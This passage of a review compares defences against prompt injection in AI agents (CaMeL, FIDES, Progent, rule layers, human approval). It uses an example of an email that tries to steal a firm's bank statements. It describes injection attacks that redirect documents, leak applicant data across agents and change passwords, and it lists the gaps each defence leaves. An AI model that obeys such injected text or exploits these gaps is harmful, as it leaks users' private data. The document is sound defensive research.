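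Dana's assistant would lose its send tool as soon as it opened the first message of the weekend, so it couldn't answer any suppliers. Under Dongol's definition, this isn't a failure, because the imaginary agent would lose the tool too. A rule layer that blocked everything would also be secure under that definition.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) lets an agent keep its tools by deciding how to use them before it reads any untrusted text. Willison (2025) describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how CaMeL developed from his 2023 proposal to split an assistant between two models. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta".

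In Dana's case, CaMeL would work like this:

1. A planning model receives Dana's request and descriptions of the tools, but no mail. It writes a short program that opens each message, finds out whether it is an invoice query and which invoice it concerns, looks up the payment status, and replies. Anything else goes on a list for Dana.
2. When the program needs to understand a message, it passes the text to a *quarantined model*, which has no tools. This model returns an answer in a fixed form, such as an invoice number. The planning model never reads the answer.
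3. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the plan and tags each value with its source and with who may read it. An address taken from an email inherits the email's tags. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the firm's policies, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as Python functions.

The passage about bank statements in the stranger's message may completely fool the quarantined model. But that model can't send anything, and the plan has no step that attaches a bank statement, so the theft fails even if the firm hasn't written any policies.

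Like the compromised reader agent, the quarantined model could still return another company's invoice number and so reveal whether Dana's firm had paid it. A policy that allows invoice details to go only to the address on file for the supplier that issued the invoice would prevent this. The interpreter could block any other address or ask Dana about it.

Willison's original proposal had no tags, and Debenedetti and colleagues showed why it needed them. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Text hidden in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, so the document goes to the wrong person even though every step of the plan is correct.

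### What CaMeL costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents with five models. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also helped design CaMeL, so the test wasn't entirely independent.

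They measured security on a version of AgentDojo that they had adapted for teams, with 949 attacks for each model and set-up:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues set no policies on data, so all of CaMeL's protection came from fixing the plan in advance. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but they warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might have.

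The few attacks that succeeded against individual CaMeL agents all crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, one agent read a database of job applicants that contained an injection. An orchestrator included a summary of the results in its instructions to a third agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole text as a trusted request, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent had followed its own plan correctly. The extended version fixes this by sending instructions and data separately, so the next agent's planning model never reads the data. Its average task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than with CaMeL in each agent.

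Some of the lost usefulness arises because the planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it knows what the output looks like. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a full description of every tool's output format. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt, and attributed this to the long programs CaMeL writes.

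Planning in advance is especially hard for agents that operate a computer, because they can't know what will be on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planning model write a program with many branches, while a quarantined model looks at screenshots and reports what they show. A false report could send the program down the wrong branch, so an additional check stops the task if it detects signs of an attack.

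### Tracking information instead of fixing the plan

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system. FIDES lets the model choose its next action after each result, as an ordinary agent does, but attaches two labels to every piece of data, one for whether the data is trusted and one for who may read it.

The labels combine by fixed rules. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. Before each tool call, a program can apply two policies. The first allows an action with serious consequences only if no untrusted data influenced the choice of action. The second allows a message only if every recipient may read everything in it.

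With labels alone, the first email Dana's assistant opened would make its whole conversation untrusted and block every reply. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in variables, which the planning model can pass to tools without reading the text. When the next step depends on what a message is about, the planning model can send a yes-or-no question to a quarantined model. A one-bit answer is too short to contain an injection, so a policy can let the agent act on it.

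Costa and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The attack counts leave out cases that they thought AgentDojo had misjudged, and the last column averages the four types of task:

| Design | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 50% |

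The policies stopped the attacks, and the variables recovered some of the lost usefulness. FIDES's advantage over an ordinary agent with the same policies rose from 8 to 16 percentage points with o1, a stronger model. But Costa and colleagues marked data as untrusted wherever AgentDojo places an attack, while a real firm has to choose its labels without knowing where attacks will appear. The test also left out the restricted answers, so it doesn't show how well yes-or-no questions work.

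A better model can't recover all of the lost tasks. About 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks depend on what the agent reads, such as paying a bill that is in a file. A program that tracks labels can't distinguish a real bill from an injection, because in both cases untrusted text leads to a payment. Only 5% of the office tasks, which include email and calendars, depend on what the agent reads in this way. That fits the view in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) that an email and calendar assistant can usually choose its actions without consulting untrusted data. Dana's request to handle "whatever is routine" is harder, because the assistant has to read each message to tell whether it is routine.

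### Permissions that only shrink without approval

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and puts a rule layer between it and its tools. Each rule names a tool and the inputs it may receive. For example, a rule might allow messages only to a particular colleague. The layer blocks any tool call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. It proposes changes as the agent learns more. A *solver*, a program that settles logical questions by exact methods, then checks whether the new rules would allow any tool call that the old ones blocked. If they wouldn't, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. So if an injection causes the model to propose a rule that lets the agent email the attacker, that rule can't take effect without approval.

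On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule writer, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. But Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in that test to imitate a careless user, so the solver blocked nothing and the result mostly reflects the quality of GPT-4o's rules. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so the reviewer had little to do.

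The guarantee depends on the first set of rules. If those rules let Dana's assistant send any file to any address, the theft would pass the solver's check. Progent's rules also check what an input is, not where it came from, so they can't replace the tracking in CaMeL and FIDES. Progent is easier to add to an existing agent, though, and Shi and colleagues connected it to four popular agent frameworks and products.

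### What the guarantees leave open

CaMeL prevents untrusted text from adding a tool call that wasn't in the plan. FIDES prevents untrusted or private data from flowing directly into an action that the policy forbids, and Progent prevents permissions from growing without approval. These guarantees hold even if the attacker has read all the code, but they don't ensure that the agent does its job correctly.

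False content is the most obvious gap. An injection can make a quarantined model return an empty summary, and the plan will still deliver it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* warns that a quarantined model's draft reply could contain hidden private data or a new injection aimed at the user's colleagues. An attacker can also influence which of a plan's existing branches runs, for example by making a message look routine so that it never reaches Dana's list. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that persuade an agent to favour one product over other valid choices, because these attacks don't make the agent exceed its permissions.

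An action can follow the policy and still be a mistake. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the user asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' descriptions because they were untrusted. The model didn't look at them, decided a large payment was suspicious, and changed the password. The policy allowed the change because nothing untrusted had influenced the decision.

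This protection also depends on someone writing the right policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, and that writing them by hand is error-prone. CaMeL's designers list the need to write and maintain policies as a limitation. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still hasn't fully figured out the permission system for Amazon's cloud services, so Dana would probably struggle to manage a similar system.

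Information can also leak indirectly. If an assistant visits a certain website only when the firm's balance is low, the website's owner can learn about the balance from the visit, even if the assistant sends no data. Costa and colleagues chose a definition of secrecy that permits this kind of leak because a stricter one would have blocked too many useful actions. Their model also doesn't cover leaks through timing.

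Finally, a proof applies to a mathematical description of a system, and the real software may not match it. Dongol's theorems depend on seven assumptions about the software, including that the model can't skip or alter the plan.

### Two defences that both score zero

*The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) compares two defenses that had the same measured attack success rate for very different reasons. One combined a system prompt telling the model to ignore outside instructions with a filter for words such as "transfer" and "delete". The other was a rule layer that allowed a risky action only if the platform had recorded the user's confirmation, and that checked each action's inputs against a list of permitted values.

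Yin ran 12 versions of an attack in each of 30 scenarios, using DeepSeek's chat model. Neither stack let any attack through, but the first stack failed all 20 harmless tasks, while the rule layer completed them all.

With the first stack, the model proposed the dangerous action in 23% of attacks, but it usually left out details such as the recipient, so nothing happened. The stack's score of zero therefore depended on how that model behaved under that prompt. With the rule layer, the model proposed the dangerous action in about half of the attacks, and the program blocked it every time. Better wording might change the model's behavior, but it can't create a confirmation in the platform's records.

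A score of zero can't distinguish these cases. It also isn't very precise. Even if all 360 attempts had been independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.8%. To judge the defence, an engineer has to know what stopped the attacks and whether an attacker can influence it.

Yin's next test shows that a rule layer can fail too. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, 25 of 576 attacks succeeded with no defence, 11 with a hardened prompt, and 3 with a rule layer of the second kind. Those three attacks all changed the user's password. The program treated a password change as risky, but it checked only the recipient, and a password change has none. Yin also found that the program looked for input names such as "recipient", while AgentDojo's email tool uses "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the program never checked where an email was going.

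Outside banking, the rule layer made no clear difference to attack success. Yin maintains that the layer's protection holds within the area it was designed for and that the password changes fell outside it. That describes the fault fairly, but a firm can't rely on the protection unless someone defines the area before the attack. A programmer can at least find and permanently fix a misnamed input, which isn't possible with a model's habits.

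The list of permitted values caused a different problem by blocking a legitimate rent payment. A harmless task asked the agent to pay a new landlord, and AgentDojo had deliberately given the landlord the same account number as the attacker. Permitting that account would also have allowed the attacks to succeed. A list of accounts can't resolve this, because the right decision depends on who asked for the payment.

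### Asking a person to approve

When a program can't decide whether to allow an action, it usually asks the user, but the result depends on exactly what the user approves. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply and the program then allows the next message, whatever it contains. An injection sends her private data first, which uses up the approval, so the program blocks her real reply. If she approves the exact message instead, the program blocks the injected one. An attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data matched her reply, which is a far smaller leak.

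To approve the exact message, Dana has to see the recipient, text and attachments before the assistant sends them, and she has to read them. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that people who receive constant requests may start approving everything, as most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment seemed to do. Willison points out that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged.

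Approval therefore works better if requests are rare. A policy that lets the assistant answer known suppliers at their usual addresses would leave Dana with only the unusual cases, where she is most likely to notice something wrong. Progent's figure of 6% suggests that a program can handle most decisions, though it measures rule changes in a benchmark, not requests during an ordinary working day.

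### Official advice and actual use

Official guidance recommends the same general approach. OWASP and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre tell developers to plan for injections that succeed, and the six cyber security agencies want a person to approve high-stakes actions. A firm could follow this advice with simple permission limits and no special architecture.

Products use some of these ideas. For example, Claude Code's auto mode has a rule layer in front of its checker. It is much less clear whether anyone relies on CaMeL or FIDES in everyday work, since the published results for both come from benchmarks. Sandboxing is often optional. The security company Sophos reports that OpenClaw can run each session's tool calls in a separate container, which its documentation describes as "not a perfect security boundary". Unless users switch this feature on, the tool calls run directly on the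 machine that hosts the agent.
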